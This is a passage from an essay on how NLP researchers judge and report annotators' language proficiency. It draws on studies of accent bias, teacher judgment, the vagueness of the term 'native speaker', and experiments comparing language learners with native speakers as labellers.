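Worries about online participants have grown since these studies. Kay (2025) concludes that data from Mechanical Turk "simply cannot be trusted", but that conclusion covers survey answers in general, including careless ones, and is little evidence of how many workers misstate their languages. In health research, the editorial *A call for action on imposter participants* reports that up to 68% of researchers suspect impostors or fraudulent data in online studies. That percentage could be high even if few participants were impostors.

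One annotation study, *Activating the Annotator* (2026), had a more reassuring result. The researchers recruited 104 people through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and used its screening questions to select half of them for having personal experience of the situations they would judge. When the researchers later asked about that experience again, 97 people (93.3%) gave answers that matched their screening. All 52 people selected for their experience confirmed it. The other seven were in the group without experience but later reported some, mostly because the screening question was narrower than the later one.

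This is good evidence that people answered consistently, but weaker evidence that they answered truthfully, because someone who invented an experience to qualify would have reason to repeat the story. It also concerns life experience, which nobody can test. Language skill is easier to check, yet some projects that screen annotators carefully still don't check it. For *The Shape of Power* (2026), researchers hired four annotators on Prolific, two per language, to label how social power works in film dialogue. They required native speakers with strong knowledge of the culture, trained them for two hours and set two qualification tasks to test whether they understood the labelling scheme. Anyone who couldn't follow the dialogue would probably have struggled with these tasks, but the paper describes no separate language test.

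*MENLO* (2025) shows that such checks are possible on a large scale. The project collected ratings of how native-like chatbot answers sounded in 47 languages. An outside company supplied three annotators per language, verified their identity and location, and required them all to pass its fluency certification, wherever they lived. The researchers also hired an expert annotator for each of 43 languages after a 30-minute language interview with a specialist, which would have made it harder for applicants to pass with less skill than they claimed.

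Teams without that budget can at least hide which language the project needs, for example by listing 20 languages on the sign-up form and asking people to tick every one they read. Someone who ticks 16 of them is probably guessing. The form should also stop people from coming back with a different answer, since some workers in Chandler and Paolacci's studies learned what to say from being turned away.

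## Why researchers' impressions of annotators' skill are unreliable

Researchers who talk to applicants can catch false claims about language skill that they would miss on a sign-up form. Someone who knows no Amharic will not get through five minutes of conversation with an Amharic speaker. Many teams therefore trust their own judgment and report that the annotators were "fluent" or "proficient".

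A researcher's impression is a judgment of someone's language skill with no stated scale, criteria or task, and no second rater to compare it with. If a paper only calls its annotators fluent, readers don't know how the researchers distinguished fluent from competent, what the annotators did to show their fluency, or whether another researcher would have agreed.

Trained examiners also rely on judgment, but in an interview such as ACTFL's they apply the same criteria to everyone, and a second examiner rates the recording. They still make mistakes, but this procedure gives them some chance of finding those mistakes.

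Doğruöz and colleagues found that nearly all descriptions of annotators' language skill in code-switching corpora were based on impressions. They write only that such descriptions "may not represent" how the annotators really perform. Their review doesn't show that the annotators lacked skill, because they did not test any annotators or relabel any data. To find out whether the descriptions are accurate, someone would have to test the annotators of some of these corpora and compare the results with the papers' descriptions.

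Without such a study, the case against impressions is an argument from what is known about how people judge language:

- The researcher may not know the language, or the variety in the corpus, well enough to judge it.
- The evidence is often the annotator's nationality, accent or casual conversation.
- Conversation shows speaking and listening, while annotation may need reading or spelling.
- A researcher who is short of candidates has a reason to accept the ones available.
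- Readers cannot check the result.

The first problem doesn't apply to researchers who are native speakers of the right variety, and the fourth doesn't affect those with plenty of applicants. The last problem applies to any researcher who describes annotators only as "fluent".

### Judging a language from outside

Doğruöz and colleagues retell a failure that Mona Diab described in a keynote at EMNLP 2022. The data for a hate speech detector contained several dialects of Arabic, but the annotators spoke only the Moroccan dialect. They made many errors, and the system eventually failed.

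A researcher who thinks of Arabic as one language would have considered these annotators well qualified. The retelling doesn't include who chose them or how, so it illustrates what an outsider can overlook but doesn't document a researcher's mistaken impression.

### How apparent origin changes what listeners hear

An impression formed in conversation also depends on what the listener expects to hear. Kang and Rubin (2009), in *Reverse Linguistic Stereotyping*, summarise experiments that Rubin had run since the early 1990s. In a typical one, American students heard the same four minutes of a lecture by a native speaker of standard American English. Some saw a photograph of a white lecturer with an English name and an American home town, and others saw one of an East Asian lecturer with a Chinese name and home. The second group heard a stronger foreign accent and remembered less of the lecture.

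To measure how prone each listener was to this effect, Kang and Rubin played two parts of a lecture about galaxies to 158 people, 102 of them native speakers of English. The same man from a small town in Michigan had recorded both parts, but listeners saw a white face with one and an Asian face with the other. The researchers calculated how much lower each listener rated the "Asian" lecturer on qualities such as friendliness. These differences explained roughly 9% to 12% of the variation in how well people understood the "Asian" lecturer, how foreign they thought he sounded and how well they thought he taught.

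That is a modest share, and part of it may come from the method. The difference scores include ratings of the "Asian" lecture, so a listener who was bored during it could have rated it lower on everything. The result for understanding is harder to dismiss, because it came from a test in which listeners filled 52 gaps in a transcript.

Later results are mixed. Hanulíková (2021), in *Do faces speak volumes?*, played standard German, a regional accent and a Korean accent to 172 Germans while showing them photographs of white or Asian women. Overall, listeners rated every accent worse when they saw an Asian face. The effect was strongest among people over 70, and adults aged 30 to 45 showed no effect. This is mildly reassuring, since many people who run annotation projects are probably about that age, but the group had only 50 members.

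Ritsema, Workye and Weatherhead (2024), in *Language Experience Influences Sociolinguistic Development*, played English with a real Mandarin accent to 280 people, half of whom saw a white face and half an East Asian one. The face alone changed neither the accent ratings nor the number of words people wrote down correctly. It mattered only in combination with factors such as the listener's attitude to non-native speakers. So the claim in *Social judgement of L2 accented speech stereotyping and its influential factors* that 25 years of studies have confirmed the effect seems too strong.

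The disagreement may come from surprise rather than prejudice. Hanulíková describes a rival account in which people expect a certain accent from a certain face and understand less when the voice doesn't match. Listeners to the galaxy lecture may not have expected standard American English from the Asian face, whereas the Mandarin accent in Ritsema and colleagues' experiment fit the East Asian face. In Hanulíková's own data, an Asian face helped teenagers and older adults repeat sentences in Korean-accented German. Whichever explanation is right, a researcher with expectations about an applicant could hear the same speech differently from a researcher without them.

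Researchers nearly always know where their annotators come from, and this may bias their impressions more than race does. *The Power of Prejudice in Accent Perception* (Rubin, 2012) reports an unpublished experiment in which listeners saw a white, black or Asian lecturer identified as American or foreign. Nationality accounted for 6% of the variation in accent ratings and 8% of the variation in comprehension, while race accounted for no significant share of either. The lecturer's perceived attractiveness accounted for 17% of the variation in accent ratings.

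Rubin thinks trained listeners are affected too. In *Testing the malleability of teachers' judgments of second language speech*, teachers' ratings of people speaking German as a second language also varied with the social context and with whether the teacher was a native speaker.

*Is Your Accent Right for the Job?* (Spence, Hornsey and colleagues, 2024) pooled studies of hiring decisions and found that people judge candidates with a standard accent to be more employable. Part of the reason may be practical, since an employer may worry that customers won't understand a worker, but that worry doesn't apply to someone who labels tweets alone. Kang and Rubin also cite evidence that an accent sounds stronger to people who don't know it. A researcher from Madrid may therefore hear a strong accent in a Cuban American from Miami who could be the best available reader of Spanish-English tweets from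 that city.

None of these experiments involved researchers choosing annotators, and most were about accents in English. They show that irrelevant information can change how people judge speech, but not how often this happens in annotation projects.

### Talking and reading

Even if the researcher hears the applicant without bias, a conversation is the wrong test for much annotation work. Accent and intelligibility are separate, as Hanulíková notes, so a person can have a strong accent and be perfectly easy to understand. Reading skill is even harder to judge from a conversation. The Bambara transcribers who spoke well but had only recently learned to write the language would have seemed proficient to anyone who talked with them.

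A hiring conversation is also likely to cover pay, deadlines and perhaps the applicant's studies, which are easy topics with standard vocabulary. Someone can discuss them comfortably in Hindi and in English but not understand a sarcastic tweet that mixes the two. Conversely, an applicant who reads such tweets every day may seem less proficient than they are because they are shy with a professor.

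Rubin and Smith (1990), in *Effects of accent, ethnicity, and lecture topic on undergraduates' perceptions*, found that the strength of a Chinese teaching assistant's accent had few direct effects on 92 American students. The lecture topic and the instructor's ethnicity tended to matter more.

### How well teachers judge their students

Teachers form opinions of students' abilities over months, and researchers have often compared these opinions with test scores. *Teachers' judgment accuracy* (Kaufmann, 2024) combined 122 such studies covering almost 86,000 students and found an average correlation of 0.58. In the 31 studies with separate figures for each subject, the correlation was 0.60 for language and 0.59 for mathematics.

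By the formula used earlier for self-ratings, a correlation of 0.58 means that about 70% of the students teachers place in the top half also score there on the test. For people rating their own language skill, the figure was about 65%. Someone who knows a person well and sees their work therefore seems to judge that person's skill slightly better than the person does, although the two sets of studies cover different people and tests.

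Kaufmann also gives a correlation of 0.65, corrected for measurement error in both the teachers' judgments and the tests. That figure doesn't apply to a researcher's impression of annotators' skill, because readers of a paper get the researcher's judgment with its error included. Correcting only for error in the tests gives a correlation of 0.62.

Researchers will usually judge skill less accurately than teachers do. Teachers mark students' written work and can compare each student with a whole class, while a researcher may meet three annotators once. *Accuracy of teachers' judgments of students' cognitive abilities* (2016), a meta-analysis of 33 studies of abilities such as intelligence and creativity, found an average correlation of 0.43 between teachers' judgments and students' test scores. The correlation was lower when the students were preselected and when teachers had no frame of reference.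 Both conditions are common in annotation, since people who volunteer to label Tamil tweets mostly know some Tamil, and the researcher may have nobody to compare them with.

A correlation also measures only whether teachers rank students correctly. A teacher who overestimates everyone by the same amount can have a perfect correlation. Someone hiring two annotators mainly needs to know whether both read well enough, which a correct ranking doesn't show.

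### Too few candidates

Doğruöz and colleagues write that claiming to know the languages is often enough to get hired, especially when there are few eligible candidates. They cite no data for this, but it is plausible, because a researcher with a deadline and only one applicant who reads Nepali has an incentive to judge that applicant fluent.

When applicants are scarce, researchers end up with less skilled annotators even if they judge applicants honestly. Suppose a researcher's impressions are as good as teachers' judgments, with a correlation of 0.58, and that skill and impressions are normally distributed. If the researcher hires the tenth of a large pool who seem most skilled, those hired will on average be about one standard deviation more skilled than the typical applicant. If the researcher has to hire three-quarters of the pool, the advantage falls to a quarter of a standard deviation.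 The second group is much weaker even though the researcher's judgment is equally accurate, and the paper would describe both groups as "fluent".

### Two ratings of the same recordings

In *Speaker Role and Language Diarization for Analyzing Multilingual Interviews for Language Proficiency*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared two sets of ratings of the same speakers, which is impossible with unscored impressions. They studied interviews with people aged 60 or over in India. Participants told a familiar story, such as the *Ramayana*, in up to three languages they said they knew. This produced 548 recordings of about a minute each.

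Raters from an outside transcription agency scored fluency and grammar together on a scale from 1 to 5, with a written description for each point. A 2, for example, meant hesitant speech with some unfinished sentences and errors that sometimes hid the meaning, and a 4 meant smooth speech with few hesitations and some errors. Co-authors familiar with Hindi, Telugu, Marathi and English then independently scored 104 of the recordings on the same scale, at least 25 in each language.

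| Language | Correlation | Weighted kappa | Scores within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.559 | 0.391 | 70% |
| English | 0.513 | 0.417 | 78% |
| Marathi | 0.400 | 0.159 | 64% |
| Telugu | 0.079 | 0.049 | 72% |

Weighted kappa penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. By this measure, agreement between the Telugu ratings was barely better than chance, and Xu and colleagues excluded all 99 Telugu recordings from their proficiency analyses.

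The last column alone would have hidden the problem, because Telugu looks slightly better there than Hindi. But the agency's Telugu scores varied little, with a mean of 2.4 and a standard deviation of 0.6. If the agency gave every speaker a 2 or a 3, someone picking scores from 1 to 5 at random would be within one point of the agency 60% of the time, so 72% is not much better than chance.

The narrow range also lowers the correlation, and fewer than 30 recordings per language is a small sample. The true Telugu correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to above 0.4, so the raters may have agreed more than the table suggests. The figures don't show whether the agency's raters, the co-author or both were at fault. Xu and colleagues describe the agency's raters as proficient in the languages and the co-authors as familiar with them, but neither proficiency nor familiarity was measured.

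In the other three languages, speakers who talked for a larger share of the recording tended to get higher scores. This may be because fluent people have more to say, but raters may also give some credit for talking a lot. If so, a researcher in a hiring conversation could do the same.

These raters had a scale, written criteria, the same storytelling task for everyone and recordings they could replay, yet their highest correlation with a second rater was only 0.559. Researchers who judge skill from casual conversation have none of these aids. If their judgments of Telugu speakers were as unreliable as those in the table, neither they nor their readers would find out. Even Xu and colleagues report no second ratings for the remaining languages, which account for 164 of the 538 scored recordings.

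The scale covers only speech, too. A storyteller could earn a 5 in Telugu without being able to read it.

### When the researcher knows the annotator well

A natural objection is that some researchers know far more about an annotator's skill than a test could show. For example, a linguist who grew up speaking Guarani and Spanish might have worked for eight months with an annotator from the same town. She has read the annotator's messages, argued with her about difficult posts and heard her explain jokes. No vocabulary test would reveal as much, and there may be no test for Guarani. Even where a short test such as LexTALE exists, it would be silly to prefer its score to the linguist's judgment, because the score tracks general proficiency only weakly.

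The linguist does have this knowledge, but readers cannot tell, because they see the same word "fluent" whether it comes from her or from someone who met the annotator once on a video call. Knowing the annotator well may also bias the judgment. Rubin warns that people who spend much of their time with non-native speakers may become lenient about what counts as comprehensible, and a friend or supervisor may be more lenient still.

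The linguist could make her knowledge reportable by writing down:

- her own background in the language and variety
- how long she has known the annotator, and whether she hired her
- what she has seen the annotator do, such as read posts, write messages or transcribe speech
- what the annotator would have to do to count as good enough
- what a second person who knows the annotator thinks, without having heard her opinion first

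She should also make the judgment specific. An earlier meta-analysis by Südkamp and colleagues, which Kaufmann describes, found that teachers judged more accurately when they knew what the test would measure and when the judgment was very specific. For annotators, that could mean predicting a score instead of choosing an adjective. Here is an invented example:

> The second author grew up speaking Guarani and Spanish in Asunción. She has worked with the three annotators for eight months but did not hire them. Before they labelled 40 test posts, she and a colleague from the same city separately predicted how many labels each annotator would get right. She predicted 36, 33 and 25, and her colleague predicted 35, 34 and 30. The annotators got 35, 31 and 27 right. Two other authors had agreed on the correct answers beforehand.

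The second author's predictions were never off by more than two posts, while her colleague overestimated two of the annotators by three posts each. The predictions are still useful once the test results are in, because 40 posts cover only a little of what an annotator will meet. The second author also has an opinion about things the test left out, such as old-fashioned spellings or rural insults, and her accuracy gives readers some reason to trust her on those. It also gives them some idea of how far to trust her judgment if the project later hires a fourth annotator in a hurry.

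## What "native speaker" does and does not say about skill

When researchers report annotators' proficiency at all, they usually call them native speakers, though the count by Kunilovskaya and colleagues also includes annotators whose ethnicity matched the language. The term refers to a person's life rather than to a researcher's impression of them in conversation, which makes it seem safer, but it can refer to several different facts, some of which have little to do with whether the person can label a tweet.

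### What the term can mean

*The Problematic Concept of Native Speaker in Psycholinguistics* (Cheng, Burgess and colleagues, 2021) identifies three recurring ideas in researchers' definitions of a native speaker: a person's history with the language, their proficiency and their identity. One definition of a native speaker of Swedish required Swedish to be the only language spoken at home in childhood, the only language of instruction at school, and the majority language everywhere the person had lived. Another included a vocabulary of about 20,000 words and "native" pronunciation, which makes the definition partly circular.

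For annotation, it helps to divide the idea further into seven parts, each of which can be true of a person when another is not. Cheng and colleagues wrote the profiles of Amy and Leela below as examples; the other cases are real.

- First language learned: Amy, who left Hong Kong for Toronto at two, spoke only Cantonese at first. She no longer considers herself fluent in it.
- Age of learning: Amy started hearing English at preschool when she was three. That is early enough for some definitions of "native", although English was not her first language.
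- Language of schooling: Leela, from Kerala in India, went to an English immersion school from the age of four but spoke mostly Malayalam at home.
- Present dominance: Amy uses English for almost everything except talking to her parents, yet she doesn't fully identify as a native speaker of it.
- Variety: one annotator for *Annotating Compositionality Scores for Irish Noun Compounds is Hard Work* (2025) speaks the Irish of Connemara at C2, the top level of the European scale, but learned it as a second language.
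- Identity: young Dene Tha people in Alberta, Canada, may consider themselves native speakers of their community's language without speaking it fluently.
- Skill: a man who grew up in Pakistan gave himself the top rating for speaking, listening, reading and writing Hindi-Urdu. Asked whether he was a native speaker of it, he answered no.

The man from Pakistan had spent his first 35 years in places where Hindi-Urdu was dominant, but he would not have volunteered if the researchers had advertised for native speakers. Asking for native speakers can also attract people who are less proficient in the language. Cheng and colleagues explain that a person in Kyrgyzstan will probably name Kyrgyz as their native language even if they learned Russian in early childhood and now speak mainly Russian, because Soviet policy tied "native language" to nationality. A sign-up form that asks for native speakers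 of Kyrgyz could attract people who read Russian much better.

### Hard cases

A heritage speaker grows up with a minority language at home while a different language dominates outside. *Heritage Speakers as Part of the Native Language Continuum* notes that schools often support only the majority language. Heritage speakers are native speakers by birth, but according to *Deconstructing the Native Speaker*, some researchers have equated nativeness with high proficiency and dominance and so excluded them.

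*Heritage language and linguistic theory* gives the hypothetical example of Samantha, a Korean American from Los Angeles. She uses Korean with her family and at church, but feels more comfortable in English and prefers to read in it. She might be excellent at annotating recorded conversations between Korean American relatives, who may switch languages in ways she hears every week, but she would be a riskier choice for Korean court judgments. Amy can read and write only a little Chinese, so she could not label Cantonese posts. Both women could truthfully say that they learned the language first.

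A first language can also fade, which linguists call attrition. This happens to some people who emigrate as adults and come to rely on the language of their new country. Under one definition that Cheng and colleagues quote, such a person eventually becomes a non-native speaker in the judgment of their peers. A definition based on birth would still count them as a native speaker, so two researchers could classify the same emigrant differently.

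How much this matters depends on the labels. Someone who left Seoul thirty years ago can probably still mark the nouns and verbs in a Korean sentence, but they may not recognise this year's slang, even if they have forgotten no Korean.

Third, a language name can cover very different varieties. The Moroccan annotators in Mona Diab's story about a failed hate speech detector could all have ticked "native speaker of Arabic". A native speaker of the wrong variety may be worse at labelling offence, irony or slang than a foreigner who has lived in the right city for ten years. The mismatch matters much less for formal news in Modern Standard Arabic, which people across the region learn at school.

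English has the same problem. *Native Design Bias* (2024) separates "Western native" annotators, who learned English from native speakers from countries such as the UK, the US, Australia or Canada, from all others. This definition makes the variety of English explicit, but a Nigerian or Singaporean who has spoken English since birth would presumably be grouped with a German who learned it at school.

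### Two annotator descriptions from 2026

Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, had people rate sentences in which a language model had mixed English with another language. They write in the main text that they recruited native speakers for each language pair. An appendix describes 17 annotators for 12 languages, and the four who rated Japanese are more varied than the main text suggests. One is not a native speaker but is fluent and has lived in Japan for over eight years. Two are native speakers who grew up in Southeast Asia and attended international schools. Only the fourth is described simply as a native speaker.

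The annotators scored how natural each sentence was from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that it read as if a native speaker had written it. Someone schooled in Japan would be the obvious judge of ordinary Japanese prose, but the two annotators who went to international schools may have more relevant experience with Japanese mixed with English, since they may well have mixed the languages every day. Their idea of a natural mixture could also differ from that of someone in Osaka who mostly meets English as loanwords. Winata and colleagues report that annotators rated sentences with Japanese grammar as more natural on average, whatever their own first language. This supports the overall pattern but doesn't show that the annotators agreed on particular sentences.

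Nine of the 12 languages had a single annotator, which makes the languages hard to compare. When the model had to keep English grammar, its Hindi-English sentences averaged 4.38 for naturalness and its French-English ones 1.09. Such sentences may be much less natural in French, or the annotators may have differed in strictness. One person rated the Hindi and two rated the French, and we can't tell how strict any of them were from the label "native speaker".

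Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CulturALL*, built a test of chatbots' local knowledge, with 2,610 questions in 14 languages. Fifteen volunteers wrote, revised and checked the questions. Lin and colleagues state that each of them is either a native speaker or "near-native", having lived and studied among speakers of the language for over five years without a break. Eleven are native speakers. Their table describes the other four, all Chinese, like this:

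| Language | Years of study | Years of residence |
|---|---|---|
| English | 20 | 5 |
| Japanese | 10 | 1 |
| Korean | 10 | none given |
| Spanish | 8 | none given |

None of the four meets the stated criterion on these figures, although the English annotator only just misses it. The table may leave out some time abroad, or Lin and colleagues may have counted years of study at home. Either way, "near-native" is based on years, and people who have studied Japanese for ten years can differ widely in skill. All the volunteers first had to label ten trial examples accurately, which would probably have exposed anyone who struggled badly with the language.

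Chatbots did worse on the Japanese questions than on those in most other languages. The subjects may be difficult, or the wording of some questions may be slightly off, which an annotator with one year in Japan could easily miss. Lin and colleagues had annotators check each other's work, but the table lists only one annotator for 13 of the 14 languages. Anyone who checked the questions in those 13 languages either knew the language without being listed for it or relied on the English translation.

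Being a native speaker of a language does not guarantee understanding all its regional varieties. The volunteer annotators have ten nationalities between them, and the questions cover 51 regions, so at least 41 regions have no annotator of that nationality. The only Arabic annotator is Moroccan and may understand Egyptian Arabic well from films and television, but being a native speaker of Arabic is not evidence of this.

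The Irish project gives a more useful description. Native speakers of Irish are scarce and rarely have the linguistic training the task needed, so the researchers used three second-language speakers and reported each one's proficiency. One had C2 Irish in the Connemara dialect, one had C2 in what the researchers call non-canonical Irish, and one had B2 in the Munster dialect. The annotators also scored how familiar they were with the compounds they judged, so readers can treat ratings of unfamiliar compounds with more caution.

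### How much native speakers differ

Skill varies even among people who meet every strict definition of "native speaker". Winckel and Dąbrowska (2024), in *Language Analytic Ability, Print Exposure, Memory and Comprehension of Complex Syntax*, tested 79 monolingual English speakers in the UK, recruited through Prolific, where annotation projects also find workers. Participants read sentences such as "James will be easy to persuade Walter to help" and answered questions about them, with no time limit and the sentence still on screen.

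That sentence means that someone can easily persuade Walter to help James. Participants answered three two-choice questions about each sentence of this type, and a sentence counted as correct only if all three answers were right. Someone guessing would get 1 sentence in 8 right (½ × ½ × ½). Half of the participants got at most one of the eight sentences right, so they did no better than guessing. The group answered 97% of the easy control questions correctly, so inattention does not explain the low scores.

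Across all four sentence types, individual scores ranged from 22% to 97%. People who recognised more authors' names, a rough measure of how much they read, tended to score higher (r = 0.58). Two of the sentence types were deliberately difficult, and people don't need to understand them in everyday life.

*Different speakers, different grammars* (Dąbrowska, 2012) reviews experiments with simpler sentences. In one, supermarket workers who were native English speakers did no better than chance at saying who did the biting in sentences like "The dog was bitten by the man". Non-native speakers who also had no degree made almost no mistakes, perhaps because they had studied English grammar explicitly. Each group had only ten people, and some of the supermarket workers may have assumed that the speaker had mixed up the dog and the man.

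Later experiments avoided absurd sentences. In one, 32 native speakers with at most 11 years of education understood 86% of passive sentences, compared with 96% for 31 postgraduates and recent graduates. In another, people heard "Every bowl has a fish in it" and chose between a picture with an empty bowl and a picture with a spare fish. Less educated native speakers chose correctly 43% of the time, while postgraduates always did.

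Native speakers also vary in vocabulary. On a multiple-choice vocabulary test in their own language, 36 Polish adults scored from 20% to 100%. *The Notion of the Native Speaker Put to the Test* cites similar variation among native speakers of Dutch, related to age, education and profession.

These differences matter in textual entailment, the task of judging whether one statement follows from another, because the right label can depend entirely on the word "every" or on who did what in a passive sentence. They also matter when people rate summaries of contracts or medical reports. They should hardly affect sentiment labels for tweets, which seldom contain such constructions. The experiments show that "native speaker of English" is weak evidence that someone can read difficult English, but they don't show how many wrong labels native speakers produce, because none of the participants were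 annotating a corpus.

### The case for keeping the term

Cheng and colleagues recommend that language researchers stop using "native speaker". They object to the term's vagueness and to its effect on people who don't fit the usual picture, particularly those who grow up with several languages. Leela, for example, speaks Malayalam with elements of English, Tamil and Hindi, so she doesn't feel proficient in any language. She would be an excellent annotator for a corpus of Malayalam-English posts, but an advertisement for "fluent native speakers" might well put her off.

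Asking whether annotators are native speakers is still useful. It takes one question and works for languages with no published test, and native speakers are often highly skilled. According to *Is Adult Second Language Acquisition Defective?* (Dąbrowska, Becker and Miorelli, 2020), a large literature shows that adult learners often fall short of native-like competence, although they overlap considerably with native speakers on grammar that changes the meaning of a sentence.

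A good learner may judge what a post means nearly as well as a native speaker. In *Rethinking Annotation* (2022), learners got only about one fewer question right in every ten than native speakers did. Growing up with Korean probably helps more with judging whether a chatbot's Korean sounds natural, because many unnatural sentences are still understandable.

The strongest argument for using the term "native speaker" is that it indicates membership of a community, which a vocabulary test cannot measure. *NepPlural* (2026) treats native speakers' judgments as the correct answers when labelling attitudes to migration in Nepali comments. A foreigner with a perfect score on a Nepali vocabulary test could still misread a bitter joke about leaving home for work.

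Three native speakers of Nepali labelled 300 comments on four aspects each, and in 72 of the 1,200 cases each chose a different label. They averaged an F1 score of only 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match, against a reference that left out their own labels. People who belong to the same community can interpret it differently. A Nepali speaker whose family has never migrated may also miss things that a migrant's daughter notices immediately.

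"Native speaker" is a reasonable first criterion for choosing annotators of everyday text in one variety of one language. It describes annotators poorly in a paper, especially for code-switched text, where readers need to know the annotators' background in at least two languages. Cheng and colleagues accept that native speakers may have things in common, but argue that history, proficiency and identity describe these more precisely.

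### Questions to ask instead

*In the Eye of the Beholder* shows that a fuller description of annotators takes little effort. It collected their first language, the age at which they began learning English, and separate self-ratings of reading and writing. On average, they had started English at age 7.7. One reported growing up with both English and Asante Twi, a language of Ghana, which a single "native language" field would have hidden.

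The questions below extend that approach. Several adapt suggestions by Cheng and colleagues, and the annotator should answer them for every language in the corpus:

| Question | Labels for which the answer matters most |
|---|---|
| At what age did you start learning the language, and from whom? | Whether a sentence sounds natural |
| In which places did you grow up, and whose way of speaking do you know best? | Slang, irony, insults, dialect |
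| For how many years did your schools teach in this language? | Complex or formal text; transcription, which needs spelling |
| In a normal week, what do you read, hear and write in it? | Social media and anything recent |
| How often do you mix it with the other language, and with whom? | Code-switched text |
| Do you consider yourself part of the community that produced these texts? | Attitudes, offence, humour |

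None of these questions measures skill, so they cannot replace a short test made from the corpus. Estimates of language use added little to Neveu and Gollan's predictions of picture-naming scores, but the question about a normal week is still worth asking because those tests don't cover current slang.

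## How language skill and dialect knowledge affect labels

Facts about annotators' schooling, residence and daily reading matter only if they affect the labels. The most direct evidence that they do comes from *Rethinking Annotation*, in which Yoo and colleagues had language learners and native speakers label the same texts. The gap between the two groups was about one answer in ten, but it varied a good deal by task.

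### An experiment with 36 learners

Yoo and colleagues recruited 36 people, mostly students, who were learning English, Korean or Indonesian, and sorted them into basic (A1–A2 on the European scale), intermediate (B1–B2) and advanced (C1–C2) learners. Intermediate and advanced learners had to provide official exam results. Advanced English, for example, required a score of at least 110 on TOEFL. Basic learners only reported their own level, because they might never have taken an exam.

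Each learner did two of these four tasks:

- sentiment analysis: deciding whether a text, such as a film review, is positive or negative
- textual entailment: deciding whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it, or neither
- name recognition: marking the names of people, places and so on
- reading comprehension: marking the words in a passage that answer a question

The learners labelled 120 items per task in each language over six days. Half could use a dictionary, and the other half saw a Google translation of each text. Three native speakers of each language also did the experiment.

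Before every session, participants took a short test with five questions from official exams and ten on words in the texts they were about to label. Basic learners averaged 10.0 out of 15, while intermediate and advanced learners scored quite close together, at 12.6 and 13.3.

The scores below are correct answers out of ten, judged against the corpora's published labels:

| Task | Basic | Intermediate | Advanced | Native |
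|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 6.96 | 8.26 | 8.43 | 9.00 |
| Entailment | 6.96 | 6.38 | 6.64 | 7.59 |
| Name recognition | 7.98 | 8.48 | 7.75 | 8.99 |
| Reading comprehension | 6.56 | 7.88 | 7.71 | 8.51 |

Intermediate learners did much better than basic learners on sentiment and reading comprehension, but advanced learners did hardly better than intermediate ones on any task. On entailment, basic learners did better than both other groups. Some of these reversals may be due to who happened to take part. The 36 learners were divided among three languages, three levels, two aids and two pairs of tasks, with one learner per combination, so each learner score in the table averages only six people.

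Yoo and colleagues count sentiment among the easier tasks for learners, but sentiment has only two labels, so guessing alone gets half the answers right. Entailment has three, so guessing gets a third. If the labels are equally common, the share of items that people got right without guessing is

share = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

| Task | Basic | Intermediate | Advanced | Native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
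| Sentiment | 39% | 65% | 69% | 80% |
| Entailment | 54% | 46% | 50% | 64% |

On this measure, basic learners knew the answer to half as many sentiment items as native speakers. Labeling sentiment is easy for people who can read the text but difficult for weak readers.

Entailment labels probably depend less on language skill because much of the difficulty is in the task itself. One item paired "People standing at street corner in France" with "Some people are taking a tour of the factory". The published label was "contradiction", which makes sense only if both sentences are about the same people. Learners and native speakers alike chose "neutral", so their disagreement with the published label was not due to weak English.

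Other mistakes did come from language. An unpunctuated Korean film review said that the story was difficult but the film was worth watching. Native speakers labelled it positive, but learners labelled it negative. An Indonesian question contained a phrase that literally means "teachings believed by" but is naturally translated as "belief" or "religion". All the native speakers found the answer in the passage, and all the learners missed it.

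#### Dictionaries and translations

Learners with a dictionary did better on average than learners with a machine translation (7.72 against 7.31 out of ten, with native speakers at 8.53). The exception was English:

| Learners | With dictionary | With translation |
|---|---|---|
| English | 7.21 | 7.84 |
| Korean | 7.77 | 7.11 |
| Indonesian | 8.14 | 7.05 |
| Basic level | 7.40 | 6.90 |
| Intermediate level | 7.86 | 7.60 |
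| Advanced level | 7.99 | 7.31 |

Basic learners with a dictionary did about as well as advanced learners with a translation. Some translations were evidently bad, since everyone who saw them in the entailment task said they were wrong and even got in the way. The learners of Indonesian got English translations, so their results also depended on how well they read English.

Machine translation has improved a lot since then, so this comparison is probably out of date for widely used languages. No learners worked without an aid, so the experiment can't show how much the dictionary helped.

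#### Combining several people's labels

Corpus builders usually combine several people's labels, and Yoo and colleagues found that this narrows the gap between learners and native speakers. By majority vote, native speakers got about 19 of 120 labels wrong, compared with 21.5 for learners. However, six learners voted on each item and only three native speakers did. With three voters in each group, learners averaged about 22 errors with a dictionary and 23 with translations, which is still close to the native speakers' result.

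The average combines opposite results in different languages. In Indonesian entailment, the native speakers' vote was wrong on 10 items and the learners' on 28, but in Korean entailment the native speakers' vote was wrong on 38 and the learners' on 21. Three native speakers are too few to represent all native speakers, and some of their "errors" were probably errors in the published labels.

If three people each get 90% of sentiment items right and make mistakes independently, their majority will be wrong on about 3% of items. The native speakers' majority disagreed with the published label on nearly 9%, so they often chose the same answer against the label. In the Korean reviews, the published label came from the reviewer's star rating, and Yoo and colleagues found that some reviews can't be classified from the text alone. Label errors like these lower everyone's score and make skill look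 less important than it is.

#### Models trained on learners' labels

Yoo and colleagues also wanted to know whether learners' labels are good enough for training. They had too few real labels, so they simulated more. They estimated how the learners' majority votes were distributed for each correct label and relabelled 10,000 texts from the original corpora according to those distributions. They did the same with the native speakers' votes.

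Models trained on the simulated learner labels reached 94.44% of the performance of models trained on the published labels. These are some of the results, in percentage points:

| Training labels | English sentiment | Korean sentiment | Korean entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published labels | 89.6 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| Simulated native speakers | 87.6 | 89.2 | 74.1 |
| Simulated learners | 89.1 | 89.3 | 71.8 |
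| Corpus machine-translated from another language | 79.3 | 75.3 | 47.1 |

For Korean sentiment, models trained on labels with added errors did better than models trained on the published labels. Errors shouldn't help, so differences of a few points in this table probably mean little. The advantage over machine-translated corpora is much larger and more convincing.

The simulation also understates the harm from learners' errors, because it scatters them at random among texts with the same correct label, while real learners make mistakes on particular kinds of text. Suppose 5% of posts are sarcastic praise, such as "great, another delay", and learners label all of them positive. A model trained on those labels will learn to label such posts positive. If the same number of wrong labels were scattered at random, most sarcastic posts would keep the right label and the model could still learn from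 them.

#### Do annotators have to be native speakers?

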